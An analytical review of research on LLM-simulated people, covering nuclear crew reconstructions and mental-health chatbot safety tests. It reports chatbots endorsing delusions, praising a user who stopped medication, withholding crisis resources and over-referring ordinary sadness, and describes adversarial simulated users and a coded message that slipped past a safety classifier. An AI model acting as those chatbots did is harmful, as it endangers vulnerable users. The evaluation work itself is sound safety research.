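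A more serious problem is that the preprint is inconsistent about where its human results come from. The methods section describes recruiting 1,245 people online, but the limitations section describes a comparison with published findings that needed no new data, and a later section proposes running the same experiment on agents and people as future work. The human effects are also very close to the values of 1.54 and 0.95 implied by the published correlations that the preprint cites (r = 0.61 and 0.43, converted using d = 2r/√(1 − r²)). Such figures could come from a successful replication or from the literature itself, which the models may have learned in training. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the results are weak evidence that simulated teams can predict new human behaviour.

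### Can one multiplier correct a simulation?

Even if the human figures are genuine, the 0.70 multiplier doesn't work well in the experiment that produced it. The table shows average psychological safety in each condition.

| Leader | Culture | Simulated teams | Human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | Blaming | 2.54 | 2.81 |
| Dismissive | Learning | 3.88 | 4.09 |
| Inviting | Blaming | 4.72 | 4.75 |
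| Inviting | Learning | 6.06 | 5.27 |

An inviting leader raised the simulated average by 2.18 points in both cultures. The human average rose by 1.94 points in a blaming culture but only 1.18 in a learning culture. Multiplying 2.18 by 0.70 gives 1.53, which is about a fifth too low for the blaming culture and 30% too high for the learning one. A company deciding where leadership training would help most would learn nothing from the corrected simulation. (The preprint's text reports a much smaller difference between the cultures than its own table implies, so one of the two must be wrong.)

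The right multiplier also varies widely between settings. In Park and colleagues' most detailed simulations of individuals, experimental effects were typically 4.9 times as large as in people, so the multiplier would be about 0.2. In Wang and Hu's reliance experiment, changing an agent's wording from uncertain to confident raised reliance by 77 percentage points in people but only 32 in Mistral Small, so the multiplier would be about 2.4. A researcher with no human data from a new setting cannot choose between these values.

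A multiplier can't correct some errors. In Zhu and colleagues' groups of equals, deaths made people more likely to suspect a deliberate attack but had no detectable effect on the agents, and multiplying an effect of zero still gives zero. In groups with a leader, the simulated effect of a proposal's source had the opposite sign to the human estimate, which a positive multiplier can't change.

### What agreement on direction is good for

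Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which treatments to test on human groups. This is reasonable, because a treatment that works only in simulation would lead to just one unnecessary experiment. But researchers shouldn't drop an idea just because it fails in simulation. Telling the wargame's simulated players to reach agreement through discussion changed nothing, but that is poor evidence that the same instruction would fail with real officials.

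A simulation can get the average direction of an effect right without identifying which people or teams respond most. In their experiments on individuals, Zhu and colleagues ran 108 tests of whether a treatment's effect varied with a personal characteristic, such as age or ideology. Six tests found a difference only in people, eleven found one only in the simulation, and none found one in both.

A simulation that gets only the direction of an effect right can't support a claim with a threshold, such as that reviewers stop 95% of harmful actions. Nor is it enough for choosing between two policies when each has benefits and drawbacks. Suppose a rule that lets any crew member halt an operation prevents four accidents a year but causes two through needless interruptions. If a simulation shows the rule preventing two accidents and causing four, it gets the direction of both effects right, but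 a manager who trusted it would abolish a rule that prevents two accidents a year overall.

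## Reconstructions of nuclear accidents

Nuclear engineers would like to use simulated crews to help calculate how likely a plant is to have an accident. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this. They argue that human reliability analysis has mostly considered operators individually, whereas major accidents happen when a whole crew settles on a wrong diagnosis or silences the person who doubts it. They simulated the crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to show that language models can reproduce such failures.

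In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. An indicator light led the operators to believe the valve had closed. They thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The operators kept to their wrong diagnosis for about 138 minutes.

In 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. According to Xiao, Tong and colleagues, deputy chief engineer Dyatlov continued the test, shift foreman Akimov passed the pressure down, and reactor operator Toptunov complied although the reactor was not behaving as expected for the test.

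### Three agents and a hidden moderator

In each simulation, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 plays three crew members, one each of high, middle and low rank. Each member's role prompt describes their knowledge, responsibilities, rank and behavior under stress, which can include deference to authority or attachment to an existing diagnosis.

1. At the start of each round, a program adds plant events to a shared dialogue, following the historical timeline.
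2. The three agents speak in order of rank, highest first. Each has the whole dialogue so far.
3. A moderator, also a language model, checks what each agent said against its role, the stage of the accident and the historical record of what the real person did. If an agent has strayed, the moderator adds a corrective note to its private instructions for the next round. The note never appears in the dialogue.
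4. After the last round, another model reads the transcript and scores it on five measures.

The Three Mile Island simulation has 15 rounds of about ten minutes each, and the Chernobyl simulation has 12 rounds of about two minutes each. The scoring model produced usable results for 23 of 30 Three Mile Island runs and 19 of 20 Chernobyl runs. The table compares these results with the historical values the researchers used.

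| Measure | Three Mile Island: history | Three Mile Island: simulated | Chernobyl: history | Chernobyl: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until somebody names the right diagnosis or remedy | 138 min | 133.8 min (130 to 140) | never | never |
| Share of procedural decisions and statements that were wrong | about 36% | 36.9% (0 to 100%) | 0 to 15% | 36.1% (0 to 100%) |
| Share of safety concerns suppressed | about 100% | 100% in every run | about 100% | 100% in every run |
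| Pressure from the top passed down the ranks | yes | 11 of 23 runs | yes | 19 of 19 runs |
| Attachment to a wrong diagnosis (0 to 10) | 3 or more | 4.4 (3 to 8) | not applicable | 0.2 (0 to 2) |

A run passed if every measure that applied to the accident fell within a range based on the historical record. Ten of the Three Mile Island runs passed (43.5%), as did ten of the Chernobyl runs (52.6%). In the Three Mile Island runs that passed, the average delay was 134.8 minutes, 2.3% less than the historical 138. Xiao, Tong and colleagues consider this their strongest quantitative evidence that simulated teams can reproduce the timing of a real crew's failure.

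### What the moderator contributes

The moderator was switched on in all of these runs. In the Three Mile Island runs, it most often had to stop what the researchers call "rational override", in which an agent abandons the real crew's error for a better diagnosis. In pilot runs without a moderator, agents found the right diagnosis or began the recovery much earlier than happened historically.

The simulated delay may also mostly reflect when the moderator stopped holding the agents back. The moderator's interventions against rational override were concentrated in rounds 9 to 12, and the agents typically reached the right answer in round 13 or 14. This validation is circular because the researchers used the historical outcome to steer the simulation and then counted its agreement with that outcome as evidence.

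Xiao, Tong and colleagues reply that the moderator stands in for the norms, procedures and social pressures that shape real operators but don't appear in a transcript. That would be a good defence if the moderator only reminded agents of their rank and duties, but this one checks each diagnosis against what the real person went on to do. The pressures in a real control room act on crews whether their diagnosis is right or wrong, and they can't depend on how the accident will end.

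The researchers also describe the moderator as a targeted correction, not a script. They report intervention rates at Three Mile Island of 22.5% for rational override, 18.1% for acting too early and 8.9% for juniors challenging seniors. They describe these as shares of all interventions, but the figures add up to only 49.5%, so it is unclear what they are percentages of. Even rare interventions could matter a lot, because if a private note steers away an agent that is about to name the stuck valve, the other two never read the idea.

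The rates were lower in the Chernobyl reconstruction, which the paper attributes partly to the strict hierarchy in the role prompts. But those prompts also build part of the result into the simulation.

Researchers could easily test how much the moderator matters by giving it a false history in which the crew found the stuck valve after 60 minutes, and changing nothing else. If the simulated delay fell to about 60 minutes, the moderator would have caused the original match.

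### Ten-minute rounds

An error of 2.3% amounts to about three minutes, which is less than one of the simulation's ten-minute steps. The ten passing runs had an average delay of 134.8 minutes and a standard deviation of 5.1. Five runs at 130 minutes, four at 140 and one at 138 would give these figures. Other combinations are possible, but if this one is right, the only delay that isn't a multiple of ten minutes is 138, the historical value. The scoring model might have taken it from the timeline of plant events or from its training text.

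The delay requirement was also easy to meet. Any delay from 100 to 170 minutes counted as a match, and the simulation ended after about 150 minutes, so a crew that found the answer in any of the last six rounds would have passed.

The narrow spread matters because Xiao, Tong and colleagues suggest feeding such results into plant risk calculations. If every crew takes between 130 and 140 minutes, the calculation will treat core damage as certain when a fault destroys the core after two hours, and as impossible when it takes two and a half. A calculation for a real plant must account for how many crews are unusually fast or slow.

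### Scores that never change, and one that changes too much

The simulated crews suppressed every safety concern in all 42 valid runs. Xiao, Tong and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of a social mechanism, because no prompt explicitly told an agent to hide its own dissent. However, much dissent would have been surprising, because the prompts could make agents deferential, the most senior agent always spoke first, and the moderator corrected juniors who challenged their superiors.

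The score is also hard to interpret. It counts a concern as suppressed if others ignored or overruled it, but also if an agent should have raised it and didn't. The set-up doesn't record what agents privately believe, so the scoring model's judgement of what they left unsaid is a guess. In 12 of the 23 Three Mile Island runs, the model rated suppression as total but detected no pressure passing down the ranks. That is possible, since people can ignore each other without pressure from superiors. But before trusting the score, one would want to see the same model give a much lower one to the transcript of a crew that speaks up. The historical value of about 100% is also a judgement, drawn from accident analyses, and not a count of concerns.

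The score for wrong procedural decisions has the opposite problem, running from 0 to 100% for both accidents. Every valid run met all the other requirements, so whether it passed depended on this score alone. The researchers attribute the spread to an unreliable scoring model and call their pass rates "conservative lower bounds". But an unreliable model can just as easily pass runs that should fail, so the pass rates aren't lower bounds. If the scores had been spread evenly from 0 to 100%, about 25% of the Three Mile Island runs and 20% of the Chernobyl runs would have passed. The reported pass rates were higher, so the scores probably aren't pure noise.

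Reporting averages for only the passing runs makes the match with the historical record look even closer. To pass, a Chernobyl run had to get no more than 20% of procedural decisions wrong. The ten runs that passed averaged 8.3%, within the historical range of 0 to 15%, but all 19 valid runs averaged 36.1%, more than double the top of that range.

### Accidents the model already knows

DeepSeek-V3.2's training text almost certainly contains accounts of both accidents, and the agents have the real operators' names. *From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025) illustrates how much nuclear knowledge a language model can hold. Hildebrandt and Arigi asked Claude Opus 4.1 to write two accident scenarios for a pressurised-water reactor without giving it procedures or plant data. The scenarios were technically coherent and had realistic emergency procedures, including a valve stuck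 open and the signs that would help operators recognise it. The model's reliability analysis of the same scenarios was much worse. Two experts found that it skipped required steps and mixed up different methods, and Hildebrandt and Arigi judged it unsuitable for safety-critical use.

Contamination of this kind can distort a reconstruction in opposite directions. An agent playing a Three Mile Island operator may suspect the valve early because the model has learned how the accident unfolded, which would make the simulated crew look more capable than any real crew without hindsight. This may explain some of the rational override. The moderator and the scoring model can draw on the same knowledge, which may pull the result back towards the published account. Readers can't tell from a final figure close to 138 minutes how large each effect was. Xiao, Tong and colleagues discuss four limitations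 (the unstable procedure score, the use of a single model, the fixed rounds and the lost runs), but they don't discuss contamination.

### Accidents chosen because they were disasters

A simulation in which crews always stick to their first diagnosis and nobody ever objects would do well on both accidents but be wrong about nearly everything else that happens in a control room. *A framework for using SACADA to enhance the qualitative and quantitative basis* (Groth, Smith and Moradi, 2018) reports that by March 2018 SACADA, the NRC's database of operator training on simulators, covered 26,153 cases of a crew performing a step in a scenario. Crews performed unsatisfactorily in only 209 of these (0.8%).

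Suppose that one crew in 1,000 damages the core when a certain fault occurs. Dissent is suppressed in that crew, but also in a fifth of the crews that handle the fault successfully. Among 1,000 crews, about 201 then have suppressed dissent, and 200 of those succeed. Crews with suppressed dissent are about five times as likely to have an accident as crews overall, yet 99.5% of them handle the fault successfully. Someone who studied only the accidents would find suppression every time and never learn about the other 200 crews.

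Xiao, Tong and colleagues defend their choice of accidents by arguing that the truth about an accident exists only in the historical record, so face validity is the appropriate standard. That may be the best standard available for those two accidents. But risk calculations are about future crews, and language-model simulations of crews could be compared with recordings of real crews handling emergencies in simulators.

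### Synthetic operator data

Another proposal is to have language models generate the human data that reliability analysts lack. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection*, point out that it may take 1,000 observations to see an error with a probability of one in 1,000. They had real operators work through 28 start-up, 11 shutdown and 30 accident scenarios on a simulator of a gas-cooled reactor. After each scenario, the operators filled in a questionnaire about their workload and their awareness of the situation. The researchers then had Claude write imaginary trains of thought for the operators, and used these to fine-tune a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting system, WELLA, predicts an operator's questionnaire answers from a scenario and a job description.

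The researchers measured accuracy with

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is an operator's rating, ŷ the predicted rating and ȳ the average of the real ratings. A perfect prediction scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. WELLA scored between 0.90 and 0.96 for the three reactor operators, 0.42 for the operator of the secondary loop and 0.38 for the supervisor. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without fine-tuning, nearly always scored below zero.

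The paper's main text doesn't describe any scenarios that the researchers held back for testing, so some of WELLA's high accuracy may come from memorising the training data. The figures for all five jobs combined are identical to those for the supervisor alone, apparently by mistake. The researchers themselves list WELLA as not generalisable in a comparison with HUNTER, an older simulation method.

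WELLA also predicts workload and awareness instead of errors. Xiao, Chen and colleagues present this as an advantage, because such ratings can reveal the causes of an error before anyone makes it. But an analyst who needs a failure probability still has to know how often operators fail at a given workload, which was the missing number to begin with. Generating synthetic data doesn't supply it. An error that occurs in one session out of 1,000 has about a 7% chance of appearing at least once in 69 sessions. Ten thousand synthetic sessions based on those 69 would make the estimate look precise without adding any evidence about the error.

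### Recordings of real crews

The most useful benchmark for a simulated crew is probably the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014. Cameras and microphones recorded fourteen licensed crews handling emergencies on a full-scale simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, who had not seen the results, predicted how the crews would perform.

One of the scenarios resembles Three Mile Island. A relief valve stayed partly open after the crew had used it to lower the pressure. For seven crews the control panel showed the valve as closed, and none of them ordered the backup valve shut within five minutes. For the other seven the panel showed it as open, and all of them gave the order in time. Five minutes was a tight limit because clearer signs of a leak appeared only later, so the experiment doesn't show that crews would have missed the leak for two hours.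 But it isolates the effect of a misleading indicator, which no reconstruction of a single accident can do.

In another scenario, the steam generators that cool the reactor were running dry, and two of the three level gauges were wrong. The crew had to notice this and switch to "bleed and feed", an emergency method of cooling that releases hot water from the reactor while pumping in cold. Of the ten crews in the analysis, three switched before the steam generators were empty. The other seven switched 4, 6, 7, 9, 15, 17 and 24 minutes afterwards. The estimated limit for avoiding core damage was 25 minutes, so every crew recovered.

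These crews differed in ways that the simulated ones in TEAM-SimHRA did not. In one, the reactor operator worked out that the gauges were wrong and persuaded the supervisor to act. In another, the operators suspected the same thing, but the supervisor disagreed and the crew switched seven minutes late. Two of the three crews that switched in time did so almost by accident, after letting the pressure rise until it triggered a different rule. Anyone who compared only successes and failures would count a success like this in a simulation's favor, even though it happened for the wrong reasons.

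The study can't test a simulation's absolute error rates very well. When a leak was harder to diagnose, 7 of 14 crews missed the time limit, which is compatible with a true failure rate from about 23% to 77%. The crews also came from a single plant and worked with one operator fewer than usual. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) made a similar comparison on an American plant's simulator, which could help show whether a result carries over to another plant.

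SACADA has far more data and is better suited to testing error rates. The NRC has publicly released part of it, with results up to March 2019. The files cover detecting alarms, reading instruments, diagnosing problems, deciding what to do and carrying out actions. For each of these, they give the number of attempts and how many were unsatisfactory under each combination of circumstances. They contain no dialogue, so they can't be used to test whether simulated operators speak up as often as real ones.

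Researchers could also use SACADA to check whether simulated crews fail at the same points as real ones. According to Groth and colleagues, the 209 unsatisfactory performances fell on 149 of the 2,155 different steps. If they had been scattered at random, they would have fallen on about 199 steps. Real crews therefore seem to have trouble with the same steps, although some of the clustering may be due to more crews attempting some steps than others. A simulation could match the overall failure rate of 0.8% and still spread its failures too evenly across the steps.

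For control rooms with digital displays, the NRC has turned to HuREX, a Korean project that collects data from licensed operators on full-scale simulators. *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) offers two other kinds of evidence: 59 official reports of significant events at Chinese plants, and 518 instrument checks by six graduate students. The researchers acknowledge that the event reports may leave out problems that operators corrected before they became serious. As a benchmark, the reports would have a milder form of the same flaw as the famous accidents.

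### A better test

A better test would have no moderator, or at most one without access to the outcome. The role prompts would describe each person's job and training but not the mistake they are about to make. Any description of the juniors' deference would have to come from interviews or earlier sessions with that crew.

The simulation should use events that the model can't recognise. A useful first check is to change the names, the type of plant and the order of events in a famous accident, and in some versions the ending too. If the valve has closed and the crew's first diagnosis is correct, an agent relying on its memory of Three Mile Island would look for a leak that doesn't exist. However, the model may still recognise a disguised accident, and the Halden results have been public for years. The main test therefore needs new, unpublished recordings, with the simulation's predictions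 fixed before anyone compares them with what the crews did.

Those recordings should come from ordinary training sessions and not be selected for failure, so that most of them end well. Raters would score human and simulated transcripts by the same rules, without being told which are which, and would record how long each crew took and how close it came to the limit. If they only counted cases of core damage, ten crews like those at Halden would score zero, and so would a simulation in which every crew solved the problem instantly. Recording the times would show the difference, because seven of the real crews were late and one came within a minute of core damage.

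Researchers could start with the two versions of the stuck relief valve. Simulated crews should usually miss the leak in the first five minutes when the panel shows the valve as closed, and usually catch it when the panel shows it as open. If they miss it in both versions, or catch it in both, nobody should use them to judge the design of a control panel, even if they closely reproduce the events at Three Mile Island.

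## Chatbot safety tests with simulated vulnerable users

To test a chatbot's safety, researchers have a language model play a user in distress and examine how the chatbot replies. The simulated user has to write messages that a real user might write, but it doesn't have to make errors at a realistic rate. This is a less demanding standard than for a simulated control-room crew, which is useful only if it makes the mistakes that real crews make.

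*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents with an early, more general version of this method. GPT-4o played well-meaning and malicious users in 132 scenarios in areas such as health care and finance. Over more than 8,000 simulations, the agents did something risky 62% of the time. For example, one prescribed a controlled drug without verification. The researchers found the simulated users believable in 92 of 100 sampled conversations, but warn that doing well in these simulations doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere.

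### Thirty simulated users and nine chatbots

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) introduced a test called SIM-VAIL in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They suspected that a chatbot's supportive behavior can worsen a user's illness. For instance, reassuring a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may briefly relieve their doubt but strengthen their need for more reassurance.

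SIM-VAIL creates 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six intents. The user may want agreement with a distorted belief, help with a risky action, reassurance, a close bond with the chatbot, agreement that the symptoms are trivial, or admiration for an extreme mental state. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations.

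Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the users. It was told to stay in character while planning messages likely to make the chatbot fail, but not to ask directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. A conversation ended when Sonnet judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful).

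The most concerning replies went to users with psychosis and mania, and the least concerning to users with OCD. The combination of condition and intent also mattered, as users with OCD got more concerning replies when they wanted a close bond or help with something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok. A simulated healthy adult with the same six intents got significantly less concerning replies.

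Replies also became more concerning as conversations went on. When the researchers replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, its replies in the next five exchanges were less concerning.

In the clinical validation, 27 doctors rated 375 single exchanges, each with one user message and the chatbot's reply. They rated the user messages 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called only 1% clearly artificial. Their safety ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated judge's and at 0.41 with one another's, so the judge agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, which wasn't much. Ten of the doctors stated a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. One of the researchers, a psychiatrist, also scored a third of the full conversations and agreed more closely with the judge (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement).

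The 27 doctors therefore couldn't say whether a real person would have carried on in the same way for ten messages. The study also doesn't show how many real users resemble any of the 30 simulated ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues say that the simulated users aren't calibrated against real patients.

### VERA-MH and its makers' doubts

VERA-MH, from the mental health company Spring Health, tests only how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a language model plays 100 personas. Thirty each are at high, medium and low risk of suicide, and ten are at no risk. A second model then answers up to 35 short questions about each conversation, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts.

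Early simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time, thanked the chatbot profusely and described their state of mind between asterisks. The researchers have since told the model playing the users to match each persona's language and to end the conversation if the chatbot stops being useful.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 conversations from an earlier version with ten personas. The clinicians mostly agreed with each other about the chatbots' safety (0.77 after correction for chance), and the automated judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The clinicians were less convinced by the simulated users, rating them 3.43 out of 5 for how they presented their problems and 2.89 for how they communicated, and complained mainly about repetition. A smaller check in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025)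 had found the simulated users highly realistic.

The personas also had instructions to reveal a low, moderate or high amount about their suicidal thoughts. The clinicians' ratings matched the instructed level only 36.5% of the time, hardly better than the one third expected from random guessing. A company could therefore believe it had tested its chatbot on people who only hint at their distress when many of the simulated users had spoken openly.

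Belli and colleagues doubt that good realism ratings would establish that the simulated users are realistic, because nobody has defined what the simulated conversations should be compared with. Clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. The model may also be portraying stereotypes, so the researchers gave the personas no race and kept their names out of the prompt.

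### SimAI and expert role-play

Li, Narang and colleagues (2026), in *SimAI*, tried to give simulated users a psychology by representing each one as a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events, with arrows showing which of these trigger or reinforce others. For example, anxiety may lead a patient to avoid talking about their problems, which isolates them and makes them more anxious.

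One model builds the network from a patient profile. A second model plays the patient, with some links hidden until the conversation brings them out. In training, the first model reconstructs the network from what the simulated patient said, and the second is rewarded when the reconstruction matches the original. This teaches the second model to express the network it was given, but, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that real patients' minds work that way.

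Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated their authenticity 4.60 out of 5, higher than that of any of three older simulators. For staying in role, the simulated patients scored 3.87, compared with 4.47 for the best older simulator. But these were interviews between a patient and a therapist, so Belli and colleagues' objection also applies.

For the safety test, 42 simulated users talked to GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers used prefilling, which means giving a chatbot an existing conversation as if it had taken part. GPT-4o was the riskiest and Claude the safest.

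Li and colleagues compare these results with *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed man who comes to believe that he lives in a computer simulation. Nicholls and colleagues gave the resulting 116-turn conversation to five chatbots. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro were among the riskier ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the two safer ones.

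Li and colleagues report that their simulated users exposed the same patterns of failure as the role-play, including excessive agreement and bad advice. The comparison is only qualitative, and some of the similarity comes from their use of Nicholls and colleagues' framework to score the chatbots. Counting the failures that the role-play exposed and the simulated users missed would give better evidence of what the simulation can replace.

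### Why one harmful reply is evidence

Suppose a simulated user writes that it has stopped taking its medication and finally feels awake, and the chatbot congratulates it. There is no real patient, but the exchange is still some evidence of how the chatbot behaves.

1. The chatbot's reply depends on the text it receives and not on who wrote it.
2. A real person could send this text, or something close enough to get the same reply.
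3. The reply could harm a person who had sent it.
4. Therefore, the chatbot can fail a real person.

The first premise is true of the language model, but the public uses a product built around it. Weilnhammer and colleagues sent their messages directly to the models, without the extra instructions, filters and memory that a product may have. A filter might have blocked the harmful reply, and memory of earlier conversations might have made it worse. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares testing models directly with testing them through a product's interface, and notes that researchers almost never test the interfaces people use.

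It can be hard to judge whether a reply is harmful. When Bentley and colleagues' clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". An automated score is therefore weaker evidence than a transcript that several clinicians have read and judged harmful. Judges can also miss harm when they don't know the user. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) describes real conversations whose safety scores fell from the top to the bottom of the scale once the judge had the user's accumulated profile. Some contained generic advice that was wrong for that user.

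### How plausible the message has to be

The second premise can hold even if few users would send the message. Nicholls and colleagues cite more than 900 million ChatGPT users, so a message that only one user in ten million would send would still come from about 90 people. The premise doesn't hold for a string of nonsense characters that breaks the chatbot's safety training, because nobody in distress would type it.

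Long dialogues are harder to assess because each message may be plausible while the whole conversation is not. For instance, the simulated user may raise the pressure at every step, however the chatbot responds. The test's validity depends on whether the chatbot fails because of such unrealistic parts. The low probability of the exact conversation is not itself a problem, since the same is true of every long conversation, including real ones.

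SIM-VAIL replaced the user message just before the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one and had the chatbot answer again. The new replies were much less concerning, which is some evidence that the failures depended on how the simulated user wrote. If real users in the same state would write the calmer message, some of these failures would rarely happen. A researcher can check whether a failure depends on doubtful parts of the simulated user's messages by rewriting those parts in several ordinary ways and seeing whether the chatbot still fails.

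Real conversations with chatbots can be strange, so strangeness alone is a poor reason to dismiss a simulated one. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One tried to found a church, and another wanted revenge on an AI company for killing his AI girlfriend. The group's 4,761 conversations had a median of 14 messages but an average of 82, so some were extremely long, whereas SIM-VAIL's conversations stopped at 20 messages.

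Tests can also use real conversation histories instead of invented dialogue. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave newer chatbots 589 excerpts from 18 such people's conversations and scored each chatbot's next reply. All the chatbots still showed some of the harmful behaviours. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

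Replaying real conversations answers the objection about invented users, but the person's later messages respond to the original chatbot and might have been different if a safer one had replied. The percentages aren't rates for ordinary use, because the researchers chose excerpts that contained harmful behaviour. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, did better on the rerun. It showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 50% of its replies, compared with 86% in the originals.

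### What a clean result shows

If a chatbot gives no harmful reply in any simulated conversation, concluding that it is safe requires a much stronger premise, that these simulated users would have exposed a chatbot that would fail real people. For that to be true, the simulated users must cover the kinds of conversation that real people have, and the judge must recognise every failure.

A failure rate has a similar problem. Let f<sub>i</sub> be the chance that the chatbot fails in conversations of kind i, s<sub>i</sub> the share of that kind in the simulation, and r<sub>i</sub> its share in real use. Then

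simulated failure rate = Σ s<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> and real failure rate = Σ r<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>.

The two can differ widely even if the chatbot treats real and simulated users exactly alike. Here is an invented example for conversations about self-harm.

| How the user mentions self-harm | Chatbot fails | Share of simulation | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly | 1% | 80% | 50% |
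| By hinting | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| In a private code | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| All conversations | | 2.8% fail | 8.0% fail |

The simulation makes the chatbot look almost three times as safe as it is, and running more conversations wouldn't correct the error. If every simulated user hinted, the simulated failure rate would be 10%, which is higher than the real rate.

SIM-VAIL gives its 30 simulated users equal weight, and all of them try to make the chatbot fail. Weilnhammer and colleagues interpret their results as a "risk floor". That is reasonable if it means that chatbots have at least these kinds of failure. But the results don't establish a minimum rate of failure per conversation, because real users may not provoke many of the replies that a determined tester can.

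Rating simulated conversations one at a time doesn't reveal whether the mix of users is unrealistic, a point *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) makes about chatbot tests in general. A clinician might find every simulated user realistic even if the set includes no one who only hints at a problem, as some real users do.

### Can broad coverage support a limited claim?

Broad testing can support a claim about the kinds of conversations tested. If a chatbot has a failure rate of p, the chance of no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. SIM-VAIL tested each chatbot in 90 conversations. If a chatbot failed in none of them, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 3.3% of conversations of up to ten exchanges with the same 30 simulated users, played by the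 same model.

Extending the claim to other kinds of user is much harder. Even if the chatbot failed with none of the 30 kinds tested, it could still fail with up to about 10% of all kinds. That estimate also assumes that the 30 were picked at random, but the researchers chose them for clinical reasons.

Simulated users may be harder for a chatbot to handle than real ones in some ways but easier in others. They may push harder while also being clearer and stopping sooner. This weakens the best argument for expecting a chatbot that passes these tests to cope with real users, which is that simulated users are tougher. In customer-service tests, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found simulated users far too cooperative, and Nicholls and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots handle indirect warning signs worse than open ones.

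The result can also depend on which models simulate the user and judge the chatbot. When GPT-5 replaced the Claude models in both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score rose from 1.02 to 1.9. The scale starts at 1 and higher scores are worse, so the same chatbot went from nearly faultless to somewhat concerning. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that it was still the safest, but they compare its score under GPT-5 with the other chatbots' scores under the Claude models.

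Many of these difficulties don't arise for the narrower claim that a new version of a chatbot does no worse than the last one on a fixed set of simulated users. A worse result would give the developer a good reason to stop the release, but a version that does equally well might still have become worse with users outside the set.

### Ethics, conversation logs and role-play

Testing chatbots on suicidal people is unacceptable, and Belli and colleagues point out that even asking people to pretend to be in crisis raises ethical questions and is expensive. Testing one company's chatbot with VERA-MH costs about $220. A test that can expose a dangerous reply before any patient receives it is worth running, even if some of the failures it finds would never occur in practice.

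False alarms are also a problem. A developer who trains a chatbot to satisfy simulated users may end up with one that refers people to a crisis line when they express ordinary sadness, and VERA-MH marks chatbots down for unnecessary safety questions. The lack of a safe experiment on people is a reason to simulate, but it doesn't strengthen a test result that shows no failures, because evidence about how real users behave is still missing.

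Once a chatbot is in use, conversation logs can reveal behaviour that a designer of simulated users would be unlikely to think of. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. One user had devised a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting. Ash's separate safety classifier didn't flag the user's messages when they were written only in this code.

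The audit found three conversations about self-harm in which Ash gave no crisis resources. An automated judge had selected the conversations for review, so clinicians also read a random sample of 600. In that sample, Ash gave crisis resources in every case that needed them, and the researchers used the rule of three to estimate a failure rate of at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only six of the 600 involved suicide or self-harm. Success in all six is compatible with a failure rate of almost 40% among people at risk, so even real logs need to be very large to support a strong claim about this group.

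Logs also have gaps. They arrive only after release, raise serious privacy problems, and rarely show what happened to the person afterwards.

Clinicians can role-play vulnerable users before a chatbot is released, drawing on patients they have known and adapting to what the chatbot says. This is slow, and Nicholls and colleagues' results all rest on one character, Lee, but they show why long conversations are worth the effort. As the history with Lee grew, the riskier chatbots tended to get worse, while the safer ones intervened more strongly. A short test would have underestimated both the danger of the riskier chatbots and the safety of the safer ones.

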